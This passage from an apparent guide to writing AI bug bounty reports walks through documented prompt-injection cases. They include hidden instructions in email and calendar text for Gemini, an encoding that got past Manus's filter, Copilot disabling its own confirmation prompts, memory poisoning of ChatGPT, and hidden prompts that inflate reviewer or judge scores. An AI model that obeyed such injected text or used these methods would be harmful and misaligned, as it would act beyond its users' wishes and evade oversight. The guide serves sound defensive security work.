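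FireTail said hidden commands in an email could also make Gemini search an inbox for sensitive information. Demonstrating that would have made a much stronger report, but the demonstrations described in the coverage produced only misleading answers. Cyber Security News wrote that the malicious link gave the attacker covert access to calendar data, but vict0ni's account describes false details being shown to the victim, with no sign that the attacker received any of the victim's data.

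The second part of Google's answer is weaker. FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, replied that removing a social engineering risk does make users safer, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. Someone who checks the calendar entry finds different details from those Gemini gave, but only because the application passes on characters that the calendar does not show. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude blocked the method by cleaning their input, whereas Grok and DeepSeek, like Gemini, were vulnerable. Deleting the characters would stop Gemini from presenting a false organiser as real, though it would not stop phishing in general.

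Google's reply also addressed only whether this was a security bug. An attacker can send malicious invitations in bulk. If the report had presented this as an abuse risk under Google's rules, with evidence of scale, the panel would at least have had a different question to consider.

### Hidden text in Gemini's email summaries

Two months before FireTail's report, *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described a similar problem, which had been submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. The attacker sends an email containing an instruction in white or zero-size type, wrapped in a tag that makes it look like an administrator's order. If the recipient asks Gemini to summarise the email, the summary ends with a false warning that their Gmail password is no longer safe, along with a phone number to call. Gemini copies the warning word for word from the instruction.

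The victim could not see the injected instruction but did see the warning it produced, and the attack depends on the victim reading that warning and acting on it. The victim cannot tell who wrote the warning because it appears in Google's interface and looks like Google's own. Figueroa suggested that products should let users see why a line appears in a summary, which would reveal the source when the victim needs it.

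0DIN accepted the submission and gave it a moderate score for social impact, since the attack scales through bulk email but still needs the victim's cooperation. In a statement to Kovacs, in *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*, Google described its defences against misleading answers and its continuing tests, but did not say whether it regarded the case as a flaw. It said it had seen no use of the method in real attacks. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reports that journalists got Gemini to show a similar warning with a link in place of the phone number, so the behaviour was not limited to one researcher's set-up.

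Under Google's 2023 criteria, this report has the same gap as FireTail's. The text is invisible, but the account is unaffected until the victim phones the attacker and gives away a password. An earlier attack came closer to direct harm. Capitella, in *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin*, showed in 2024 that a malicious email could make Gemini display messages that trick users into revealing confidential information from their other emails. A reporter can say exactly what the victim loses in that attack, although the victim must still be deceived.

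### Manus and the late warning

The Manus agent warned its user about an injection, but too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs tested the agent's connection to Gmail in 2026. They first sent an email with a hidden instruction in ordinary language. Manus began to follow it, but a security mechanism detected the danger and stopped the action, and the agent told its owner about the malicious email.

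The researchers then looked for an instruction that the mechanism would not recognise. They tried several encodings before settling on JSFuck, a way of writing JavaScript with only a few different characters. Manus apparently set out to decode the content for display, and in doing so ran the code, a harmless test statement, on a server. Manus notified the owner only after the code had run.

If the definition of a covert injection depends on what the victim sees before the attack takes effect, the second attack qualifies and the first does not. A notice that arrives afterwards may help the owner limit the damage, but not prevent it. Manifold Security found a similar problem in Claude for Chrome, where a red banner about the assistant's powers appeared only after a session without permission checks had started, although an attacker could not start such a session remotely. The recording therefore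 needs timestamps to show whether a notice appeared before the attack took effect.

The encoding in the Manus case hid the instruction from the agent's filter, but not necessarily from the owner. JSFuck appears on screen as a long run of punctuation, which most people could see without knowing what it does. Encoding alone therefore supports only a claim that the text was unintelligible, and the reporter should prove separately that the email did not display it.

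Salt Labs called the result a clear breach of a security boundary, because Manus had run content from an untrusted email as code. It reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. The owner had not asked for this code and a stranger had supplied it, so the flaw matters even though a vendor could object that an agent like Manus runs code by design, inside an environment built for the purpose. The severity depends on what else the code could have reached, which a test statement does not show.

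### Whether hiding the text makes the flaw

There is a good argument that whether the victim could see the injection bears on whether it is a reportable flaw. Someone who asks for a summary of an email is giving the assistant permission to work on the message they see. If the application passes the model different text, it processes something the user did not approve. The vendor controls how text reaches the model, and often how it reaches the screen, so the mismatch is the vendor's error and engineers can fix it. Hiding the text also takes away the user's chance to notice the trap.

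The opposite view is that the flaw lies in letting a stranger's words trigger an action with the user's permissions, and that hiding the words only makes success more likely. A forwarding rule exposes the same mail whether the instruction was in white text or black. Assistants also process messages that their users never open, as the Copilot demonstration showed, so making the text visible would not protect those users. Hidden text is not suspicious in itself, as the marketers' preview lines show. If a vendor deletes all of it, the assistant will still follow visible instructions from strangers. Google's probability rating for abuse reports also treated concealment as a matter of degree.

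This second view is more convincing for attacks that change an account or leak data, and it matches the direction of the newer rules. But hiding matters more when the only effect is a false answer. Suppose an email says in plain type that the reader's password has been stolen, and the assistant includes this in its summary. The summary accurately reports the sender's lie. If the sentence is hidden, the assistant attributes to the message, or to Google, a claim that the reader cannot see in the email. The only defect is then the mismatch between the summary and the visible text. Google did not accept that reasoning from FireTail, so a reporter with only a false answer to show should expect resistance.

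A reporter can identify the kind of flaw by sending the same instruction twice, once hidden and once in plain black type. If the mail assistant creates the forwarding rule both times, cleaning the input will not be enough, and the vendor needs to guard the action itself. If only the hidden version works, the way the application prepares its input is part of the flaw, and the report should identify the step at which the text the model receives starts to differ from what the user sees.

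## Establishing that the injection changed the victim's account

A screenshot of a forwarding rule proves that the rule exists, but not that the attacker's email created it. The user may have set it up last year, or the assistant may have misread an innocent request. Johann Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* that ChatGPT sometimes calls tools at random because it hallucinates. A report therefore has to show that the email caused the rule and that no rule appears without the injected text.

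### From the email to the stored change

Before the email can lead to a stored rule, the model has to choose a tool and ordinary software has to check the user's permissions. That check usually succeeds because the assistant does have permission. In Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, Rehberger likens this to request forgery, an older attack in which a malicious web page makes the victim's browser send a request to a site where the victim is logged in. The site receives valid credentials, but the account's owner never chose to make the request. For the same reason, an activity log that names the user as the author of a new rule is weak evidence of whether the user chose to create it, so the reporter should also record what the user was doing when the rule was created.

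| Step | What the reporter can show | What the vendor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The text reaches the model | The raw source of the email, its time of arrival and the request that made the assistant fetch it | The model's complete input |
| The model chooses a tool | Any notice or activity entry that names the tool | The tool call, including the address it supplied |
| The software checks permission | The permissions the user had granted, and a recording of any confirmation boxes | Which policy allowed the call, and whether the user had to approve it |
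| The service stores the change | The settings page before and after, reloaded on a second device | The database entry, its time and the session that wrote it |

An outsider often can't observe the two middle steps, because many hosted assistants don't show their full tool calls. A unique detail can still link the injection to the change. If the forwarding address appears only in the injected text and then turns up in the settings, it almost certainly came from the email. Agents that run on the user's own computer are easier to examine, because the reporter can compare their files before and after the attack.

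### Single actions

Some attacks make the assistant take a single action, such as sending a message, deleting an event or operating a device. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested several such actions on Google's Gemini assistants, using their own accounts. In one test, they sent the victim a calendar invitation with injected text in its title. When the victim asked Gemini about the week's events, Gemini read the title and deleted another event. The user's settings determine whether a stranger's invitation appears in the calendar, so a report on this kind of attack should say which setting the victim was using.

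Other invitations turned on a boiler, opened a window in the victim's home and started a video call that showed the victim to the attacker. These attacks had to cross from one service to another, which Gemini's design was meant to prevent. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns tasks to agents, each with the tools for one service. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and it receives the agent's output but not the rest of the agent's working text. But the calendar agent included the injected title in its output, and the orchestrator then started the agent for the home or the phone.

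*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) breaks the video attack into stages. The poisoned event gives the attacker a way in, a false role causes the model to go beyond its task, and the video stream is the final action. A report that documents only the final action leaves the vendor to work out which earlier stage to block.

An action becomes a security matter when an outsider gets to use a permission that belongs to the victim and the result does some harm. Nassi and colleagues rated impact on four scales (financial, operational, safety and privacy) and took the highest score. Operational impact was minor if the user could easily reverse the action, as with a deleted meeting that the user can schedule again. They combined impact with likelihood to get a risk rating:

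| Action | Risk rating |
|---|---|
| Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium |
| Turning on a boiler or lights | High |
| Opening a window | Critical |
| Streaming video of the victim | Critical |

Closing a window is as easy as switching off a light, yet the ratings differ by two levels. While the window is open, someone could photograph the resident or a burglar could climb in, and closing it afterwards would not undo either. Similarly, the victim cannot undo the effects of a sent email once the recipient has read it. The report should therefore say whether the victim can undo the consequences as well as the action.

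Whether the victim notices also depends on the circumstances. Someone at home would notice a window opening, but someone who is away might not discover a running boiler for hours or days. A deleted calendar event leaves only a gap, so to prove the deletion, the reporter needs to record the event before the attack and, if the service keeps a bin, show it there afterwards.

The ratings are limited evidence. Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of threats rated high or above, but their own list shows 10 out of 14, or 71%. They rated almost every attack "very likely" because these attacks need only a laptop, the victim's email address and a common request. None of their six likelihood factors measures how often an attempt works. They also did not demonstrate every scenario separately. For example, the worm is an extension of their test on stolen emails.

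The researchers reported the attacks through Google's bug bounty on 22 February 2025, with videos, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. It broadened its confirmation requests, tightened its handling of links and added classifiers that look for malicious instructions. In its statement, Google called the attack scenarios "theoretical", which is odd given the videos, but it also said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes.

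### Confirmation steps and instructions that wait

A confirmation step pauses a tool call until the user approves it. It is reliable only if ordinary software enforces it. If the model decides when to ask, injected text can influence that decision. Rehberger ran into this problem when he tried to make ChatGPT save memories from a web page. ChatGPT refused at first, and he assumed a firm control was blocking the memory tool. After more attempts he got the tool to run a few times, and concluded that the protection existed only in the model's behaviour.

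Asking the user to confirm every action would be tiresome, so vendors look for rules about when an assistant should ask or refuse. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Gemini generally did not call certain sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted material. That would stop an email from triggering a new forwarding rule while Gemini summarised it, but the protection ended too soon.

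An attacker can get around it with a delayed instruction. The injected text tells the assistant to act when the user next gives some ordinary reply, such as a word of thanks. The assistant finishes its summary and the user replies. Because the newest message now comes from the user, the model treats the action as something the user has requested, even though the user was only being polite. Nassi and colleagues used the same principle to open the window.

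Rehberger proposes requiring confirmation for every sensitive tool call once untrusted material has entered the conversation. Nassi and colleagues propose a similar restriction on starting other agents after the assistant has read outside data. They estimate that combining such defences would leave no risk above medium, though they based this estimate on rescoring likelihood rather than testing the defences. They also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort because it relies on the user to stop the attack.

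These remedies would make a mail assistant, which reads strangers' text in almost every session, ask for confirmation so often that many users would stop reading the requests. Even so, The Stack quotes the GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin as saying that people still need to monitor what models do, although better models may eventually need fewer confirmations. In his tests of GitHub's coding assistant, Claude Sonnet 4, which has since been superseded, was the most resistant model, but he could still trick it reliably.

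For a delayed attack, the recording has to include the assistant's first answer and the user's reply. It should show that no confirmation box appeared in between and that the reply was something people normally type. A vendor may object that the user took part. Microsoft, for example, typically does not pay for flaws that need unlikely user actions. A user might well thank an assistant, but would be unlikely to type a peculiar phrase that the attacker chose.

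### Changed settings and permissions

A changed setting stays in effect after the conversation ends, even if the victim never uses the assistant again. A setting affects security if it controls who can read the account, who can act on it, or which checks the service runs.

The victim can delete a forwarding rule in seconds after finding it, but cannot get back the mail it has already forwarded. If an injection replaced the account's recovery address, the attacker might also be able to lock the victim out. Nassi and colleagues reserve their highest operational rating for this kind of lost capability.

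Services often send an alert when someone changes an important setting, so the reporter should check the victim's inbox, phone and security page as well as the assistant's window. A forwarding rule also has to be active. Some mail services send a code to the new address before they turn the rule on. The attacker can read a code sent to their own address, but a screenshot of a pending rule doesn't prove that mail will leave the account.

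Changes to the assistant's own settings deserve particular attention because a modest one may enable a much more serious change. For example, injected text could connect a new app, widen the assistant's access or switch off confirmations.

### Saved memories

Many assistants save facts about a user and add them to the model's input in later conversations. Rehberger found ChatGPT's saved memories in a section at the end of its system prompt. A sentence from an untrusted document, once saved as a memory, can therefore end up in the part of the input that is supposed to have the highest priority.

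In May 2024, Rehberger told OpenAI that untrusted material could write to ChatGPT's memory. He had succeeded with a document from a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image and, less reliably, a web page. He could plant dozens of memories at once or delete all the existing ones. His evidence showed each stage of the attack, from the document and ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notice to the new entries in the settings and a fresh conversation that used them.

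OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Its reasoning isn't public, though the label suggests it saw the flaw as a source of wrong answers. Rehberger replied that the attack altered data in the user's profile and affected every later conversation. He has the better argument, since an attack that lets a stranger delete someone's stored data does more than produce a bad answer. But his first examples, such as a false preference for ice cream and cookies, did little to show harm.

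The next month he submitted a more serious demonstration, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the planted memory was an instruction to send the conversation to the attacker. The ChatGPT app for macOS loaded an invisible image from the attacker's server and put the user's text in the image's address. Every later conversation leaked the same way. According to Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024), the victim only had to ask ChatGPT to view a link.

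OpenAI fixed the leak that September in version 1.2024.247 of the app. The fix closed only the route by which data left, so untrusted text could still write memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* later described a way to plant memories through comments on popular websites, and listed no deployed solution.

Google took a similar view of Rehberger's report on Gemini in December 2024. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein containing an injection that would take effect when the user replied. Gemini summarised the document and offered to say more about Einstein. When he accepted, it saved personal details he had invented. Google rated this an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, though the product team could still decide to fix it.

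Under Google's 2023 criteria, the report clearly showed a change to the victim's account. It was harder to show that the injection was invisible, because the waiting instruction appeared in Gemini's summary and a notice with a link to the saved information appeared when the memory changed. Those signs may help explain the low likelihood rating. The low impact rating is more debatable, as Rehberger objected, because a single false memory can affect many later decisions.

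Nassi and colleagues gave their only low rating to false information planted in the assistant's memory, but they considered only the distress it might cause. A planted memory that redirects private conversations or misstates a payment limit can cause greater harm, so the harm depends on what the memory says and what the assistant can do with it.

The best documented case of this kind of attack in 2026 used MemGhost, a tool that writes emails to plant memories in personal agents. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) reports that the tool's makers trained it on a copy of such an agent, rewarding emails that made the agent save a memory without mentioning it in its reply. They tested the attack from the email to a later conversation, mainly on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps its memory in text files and loads the most important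 ones at the start of every session. In one case, the planted memory was that the user's bank had raised their daily limit on Zelle, a payment service, to $10,000.

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the memory, did not mention it and then used it in a later session. Across 56 new test cases, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of background runs against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6. Success was generally lower when the user could see the agent's reply. The researchers started the tests with the email already in the inbox, so they did not test whether it would get past a spam filter.

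A report about memory can use the same three conditions. The reporter should record the user's memories before and after the attack, the complete reply the user received, and a new conversation in which the changed memory affects an answer or action. A user who finds a false memory can easily delete it, but nobody can take back a payment the user has already made because of it. If the attack deleted memories, the reporter should also state whether the service can restore them.

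### Changed files and code

A changed file becomes a security matter when another program runs it or follows instructions in it. For example, a command added to a start-up script could let an attacker take over a computer, while a misleading sentence added to a project's documentation might only confuse its readers.

CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot, shows how quickly a changed setting can lead to an attacker running commands. Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* that the assistant could write to files in a developer's project without approval, including a VS Code settings file that could turn off its confirmation boxes. An injection in source code or a web page made Copilot change that setting, which took effect immediately, and then run a command. In his demonstration, the command opened a calculator to show harmlessly that an attacker could run other programs.

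Rehberger also made the injected text invisible, but this version was less reliable, and the editor usually showed a warning about unusual characters. Visible text would still have been a risk to developers who open strangers' projects, since few people read every file first.

The developer could restore an earlier version of the settings file, but that would not undo commands that had already run. The editor wrote Copilot's changes to disk without holding them for review, so a developer might have noticed the edit only after it took effect. The evidence therefore has to show the order of events, including the file before the attack, the change to it, the absence of a confirmation box and the program that ran.

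Microsoft confirmed the flaw after Rehberger reported it on 29 June 2025, later told him that it was already tracking the issue, and fixed it in its August updates. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, and classifies the attack as local and requiring user interaction. An attacker can still plant the text remotely, but the command runs on the developer's machine after the developer has used the assistant. Microsoft's quick fix contrasts with OpenAI's response to the first memory report, probably because running code on someone's computer is a familiar kind of security flaw.

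### The before-and-after test

A reporter can test the mail assistant by changing only the injected text. Google tells bug hunters to target only their own accounts, so the reporter needs one account for the victim, another for the attacker and a third that sends ordinary mail.

1. Record the starting state of the victim's account, including its forwarding rules, the assistant's permissions and its saved memories.
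2. From the attacker's account, send a newsletter without the injected text. Ask the assistant to summarise the day's mail, and record its answer and the settings page. This is the control run.
3. Delete the newsletter, start a new conversation and return the account to its starting state.
4. Send the same newsletter with the injected text, make the same request in the same words, and record everything again.
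5. If a rule appears, reload the settings on a second device and compare the address with the one in the injected text.
6. Send a message containing an invented phrase from the third account to the victim, then check whether a copy reaches the attacker's account.
7. Delete the rule and repeat the control run.

If the rule appears only in the run with the injected text, that text is the likely cause. If the rule also appears in a control run, that suggests a different fault in the assistant. If the assistant says it created a rule but the settings page is empty, it has given a false answer without changing the account. The last control run helps the reporter avoid mistaking the effect of a vendor update during the test for the effect of the email. The result of one set of runs could still be due to chance, so the reporter will need repeated trials.

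Nassi and colleagues propose a similar comparison as a defence. The assistant would simulate a session with and without the outside data, and ask the user to confirm if the outcomes differed. A vendor with access to the model's full input can make this comparison more precisely than an outsider, who cannot remove hidden material that the application adds.

The reporter needs to adjust the test for other kinds of change. If the injected instruction takes effect only after the user replies, the user must give the same reply in the control runs, because otherwise the reply might explain the difference. If the change is to a saved memory, the reporter must make the last observation in a new conversation. If an agent works in the background, the reporter should wait the same amount of time in each run before checking the account.

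Google asks for short reports and prefers a brief proof of concept to a video explaining the consequences. The report should therefore begin with steps the triage team can repeat, and use the recordings to support them.

### Where exfiltration begins

Creating the forwarding rule changes the victim's account. Data exfiltration begins when the first copy of a message reaches an address the attacker can read. The distinction can affect the reward, since SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for account or data changes in its flagship products and up to $15,000 for exfiltrating sensitive data.

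An injection can leak a victim's data, change the victim's account, or do both. In one test, Nassi and colleagues made Gemini open a web address containing the titles of six meetings. The attacker's server logged the address, so the titles had leaked, but nothing in the victim's account had changed. A false memory about ice cream changes the account without revealing anything to the attacker.

In a case from January 2026, the change to the account is harder to separate from the data leak. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack found by the security company Miggo. A calendar invitation contained injected text, and when the user asked Gemini about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of them into a new event and gave the user a harmless answer. Creating the event changed the account, but the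 private details had leaked only if the attacker could open the event.

Miggo said the attacker could see the new event "in many enterprise calendar configurations". TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* instead reports that Gemini added the attacker to the event. If so, the leak would not depend on how the company shares its calendars. A reporter can settle such a question by opening the event from the attacker's account and recording the victim's sharing settings. Miggo has confirmed that the attack no longer works.

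The best proof of exfiltration is a copy of the data on the attacker's side. If the reporter puts an invented phrase in the victim's account before the test and that phrase reaches the attacker's server, the model cannot have produced it by chance. Using an invented phrase also avoids exposing anyone's real information.

The account change and the leak are worth reporting as separate defects, because a vendor may fix only one. According to Techzine, Google restricted Gemini's ability to display links, which blocked a known route for stealing data, but took no further steps against delayed instructions. OpenAI's fix for its macOS app was similarly partial. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack in which a shared file planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each question. When a vendor announces a fix, the reporter should check whether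 the injected text can still change the account, even if the data no longer gets out.

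## Establishing that the injection changed a decision about someone

A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV changes only a score, and perhaps who gets an interview, without deleting the recruiter's files or reading their mail. Screenshots of the account before and after are little help because the tool produces a new score for every CV, so there is no earlier score to compare. The reporter has to find out what score the same CV would have got without the hidden text.

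### Google's decision criterion

In its 2023 table, Google accepted an injection into a tool if the tool's answers are used to make decisions that directly affect users. To qualify under this row, a reporter has to show that an outsider's text changed the response and that someone acts on the response in a way that affects a user. Google did not define "decision" or "directly". The effect is clearly direct if a tool rejects an application and sends the rejection email, but a panel could reasonably find it indirect if the tool's score is one of five that a committee averages.

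Another row excludes incorrect output or classification that poses no "compelling attack scenario or feasible path to Google or user harm". Google wrote that row for a different kind of attack, but a triager would probably apply the same reasoning to a strange score. The report should therefore explain who uses the tool and what happens to the people it scores badly.

### Who loses

When an injection changes a decision about someone, the attacker is often the person being assessed, and the harm falls on whoever relies on the result or competes for the same place. This makes the attacker and the victim harder to tell apart than when an injection creates a forwarding rule.

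| Tool | What the attacker gains | Who relies on the answer | Who else may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of job applications | An interview | The recruiter | Candidates who miss the shortlist |
| Peer review | A better review | Editors and conference chairs | Authors of competing papers |
| Content moderation | A forbidden post stays online | The platform | People who see the post |
| Product ranking | A higher position | Shoppers | Rival sellers |
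| Automated code review | Approval of a change | The project's maintainers | Everyone who runs the software |

The person who relies on the answer, like the recruiter, is normally a user of the product, so they are the safest person to name as the victim. Whether the others count depends on the setting. People who see a forbidden post, unlike rejected candidates, usually have accounts on the platform, so they are probably users too.

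It also matters whether the number of interview places is fixed. If a recruiter interviews everyone above a certain score, a false score wastes the recruiter's time but doesn't stop other candidates from getting an interview. If the recruiter interviews only the top ten, each candidate who gets in on a false score displaces someone else.

Some attacks have a more obvious victim because the attacker worsens the outcome for someone else. A seller might plant text in the reviews of a rival's product, or a commenter might try to get another person's post removed. The reporter can then name an uninvolved person who lost something. By contrast, Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes a business whose website contains hidden text that makes a screening tool skip an audit. The missing audit may well harm someone, but it would be hard to say who.

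### Decisions, advice and answers

Sometimes the model's output determines the decision, for example when software rejects an application based on the model's score, without human review. The best evidence is then the application's recorded status, since the model's output may describe a result that the software never stored.

In other cases the output informs a person who makes the decision. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, has an assistant called Hai that helps people assess reports. Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports that in February 2024 the researchers Hacktus and rez0 put invisible Unicode tag characters in a bug report. The characters encoded an instruction to call the flaw critical and recommend a top bounty, and Hai followed it. Cyrex Entertainment's *Discovering an invisible prompt injection* describes the bug in the test report as a kind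 of cross-site scripting (a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser) that would typically be rated medium.

A human triager could still have disagreed with Hai. A report on such a tool should therefore show what the person sees when deciding. A score that sorts the queue, or hides everything below the first page, influences the decision more than a suggestion next to the full text. The person also has little reason to doubt the suggestion if the attacker's text is invisible.

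Finally, an injection may change only what a user reads, like the false meeting details that Gemini gave in FireTail's demonstration. People base decisions on almost everything they read, so if changing what they read were enough, nearly every false answer would meet Google's criterion. A sensible test is whether the product exists to support the decision. A tool that ranks applicants would pass this test, but a general assistant that someone asks about a hotel would not.

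The same line helps to identify the responsible vendor. If a reviewer pastes a paper into a general chatbot, the chatbot's vendor can fairly reply that it never offered a reviewing service, but a conference that runs its own AI reviewer can't. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, describes one such system at the AAAI conference, which from its 2026 meeting gives every paper an AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews contain no scores, so an injection could not directly raise one, though undeserved praise might still impress the people who decide.

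### How Microsoft's position changed

Microsoft had a rule about decisions before Google did. In August 2023, Microsoft promised in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) to assign higher severity when other users see a manipulated response directly, or when the response feeds into decisions that affect them. Microsoft's bounty rules in force in late 2024 similarly excluded injections that influence decisions affecting only the attacker, which implied that injections influencing decisions about other people could qualify.

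Microsoft's current classification is narrower and gives no severity rating to an injection that only influences the output. Microsoft calls this a content-related issue and assesses it under its responsible AI principles. Its Copilot programme requires a severity of at least Moderate and explicitly excludes content-related issues. A report that hidden text raised a CV's score would therefore probably earn nothing. Microsoft may change its classifications at any time, so a reporter should check the live page before giving up.

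The reporter may be able to get around this if the tool acts on its own score. A tool that moves a candidate to the next stage is using the recruiter's authority, and the reporter could argue that this is a privileged action on the recruiter's behalf. Microsoft might not agree, but the argument is much better than one based on the score alone.

The classification treats tampering with training data differently, rating it Critical if the tampered model makes decisions that affect other users. The same unfair hiring decision could therefore be Critical or have no severity, depending on whether the attacker altered the training data or the CV. One reason for the difference may be that a poisoned model can affect every user for as long as it is in service, while an injection affects the requests that include it, although an attacker can put the same text in hundreds of CVs.

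Andrew Paverd, a research manager at Microsoft, gave a simpler test in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024). He said that researchers must report an injection that harms other users, but that one that makes the AI behave slightly differently may not qualify. A changed decision could fall into either category. Microsoft (2025) likewise says manipulated output leads to a security impact only in some cases.

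### Hidden instructions in research papers

The best evidence on changed decisions comes from peer review, where many authors have a motive and researchers can test the same paper repeatedly. In July 2025, after a report in *Nikkei Asia*, Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with instructions for AI reviewers hidden in white text or microscopic type. Ten contained only a request for a positive review, and three outlined the strengths to praise and the trivial weaknesses to mention. The others contained a request to recommend acceptance, sometimes with a request for a positive review as well.

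Eighteen is a lower bound, because authors could have removed the text before posting their papers publicly. Some authors said the instructions were a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin does not accept this, because a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, and these instructions all asked for praise.

Finding the text proves that someone tried to influence a review, but not that they succeeded. In Lin's own test, hidden prompts made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for critical comments. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu and colleagues (2025) added an instruction found in real papers to two rejected ones and asked GPT-4o to review them, repeating the experiment five times. The average ratings were 8.7 and 8, but GPT-4o had also rated the papers very highly without the instruction, so the researchers could not say that the instruction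 had any effect.

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) systematically studied whether simple attacks work. Later researchers report that his results include acceptance scores near 100% for susceptible models.

The largest test, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), had 12 models review 898 papers from two AI conferences. Each model reviewed every paper with and without an instruction to write only a positive review. The researchers hid the instruction with an altered font that displayed its characters as a harmless notice, so a person saw the notice while software that extracted the text got the instruction. Looking for white or tiny text would not have revealed it.

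They looked at papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 when the paper was clean, and counted how many went up. The results for five of the models show how much they differ:

| Model | Score rose | Reached at least 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 1.8% |

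The position of the text also mattered. In a separate test of Gemini-3-Flash on one year's papers, an instruction at the end raised the scores of 91% of low-scoring papers, a larger share than at any other position. Repeating the instruction did not consistently help. A reporter who tries only one position and fails has not shown that a tool is safe.

The published table counts scores that rose but not scores that fell. This hardly matters for Gemini-3-Flash, because 76% of papers went up and so at most 24% can have gone down. It matters a great deal for GPT-5.4, where only 9.5% went up. If as many went down, the rises would be no evidence of an attack. Some percentages also rest on very few papers. In two of the three conference years, every paper that Llama-3.3-70B had scored low went up, but there were only about 30 such papers in those years.

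Li and colleagues tested models with their own reviewing prompt and no added defences. Their figures are a good reason to test a real reviewing product, but a vendor would be right to ask for results from the product itself.

### Models used as judges

Companies also use models to choose the better of two answers, or to grade essays and code. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) defines a successful attack on such a judge in a way that is useful for bug reports. A judge *f* receives a question *x* and two answers, *a* and *b*, and returns a preference *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*). The attacker adds text *δ* to answer *b*, so the judge computes *f*(*x*, *a*, *b* ⊕ *δ*), where ⊕ means joining the two texts. The attack works if the added text turns a preference for *a* into a preference for *b*. Whoever wrote *a* loses although *a* has not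 changed, so a bug report could name them as the victim.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes a test of four methods on five models. The most elaborate method searched step by step for better injected text, and succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small model. But on every model, a plain instruction to override the judge's task did better than one of the more complicated methods, so an attacker may not need much skill.

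The survey also cites a benchmark in which the choice of prompt template alone changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The template is the fixed text around the answers, and it contains the judge's instructions for comparing them. Outsiders usually can't see a vendor's template, so they can't use tests on the underlying model to predict how a product will behave. The vendor may also change the template without notice, so the date and time of each run belong in the report.

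Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, distinguish attacks by whoever wrote the content from attacks through the judge's system prompt. A bounty report should normally concern the first kind, because someone who can already edit the judge's instructions does not need an injection to change its decisions. Maloyan and Namiot recommend two defences: committees of different models, and comparisons between answers instead of absolute scores. Comparison alone won't stop an attack like the one defined above, which targets a comparison.

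### Links that plant recommendations

Businesses have begun to use injection to influence what assistants recommend. Many websites have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and free tools had made the links easy to produce.

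Microsoft illustrated the danger with a fictional finance chief who clicks such a button and weeks later signs a large contract on the assistant's advice. Its researchers counted attempts but did not measure how many changed a recommendation. They said the effect varied between assistants and over time. The figures are good evidence of motive, but they do not show that anyone bought the wrong product.

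A bounty reporter can prove the planted memory more easily than the later decision, because the memory is a change to the victim's account. It is harder to show that the injection was covert, since the link's address contains the whole prompt and appears when the user hovers over the button. A reporter who also wants to show an effect on recommendations could ask the same questions in two test accounts, one with the planted memory and one without.

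### The paired test

The same principle works for any tool that makes decisions. Take an invented tool that marks job applications "accept" or "reject". A reporter writes 50 different applications and makes two copies of each, identical except that one contains the hidden text. The tool accepts 10 of the clean copies and 35 of the copies with hidden text. Matching each application with its twin gives four groups:

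| | Accepted with hidden text | Rejected with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted when clean** | 8 | 2 |
| **Rejected when clean** | 27 | 13 |

Twenty-one applications got the same result both times, so they don't show whether the hidden text makes "accept" or "reject" more likely. Of the 29 whose result changed, 27 changed to "accept" and 2 to "reject".

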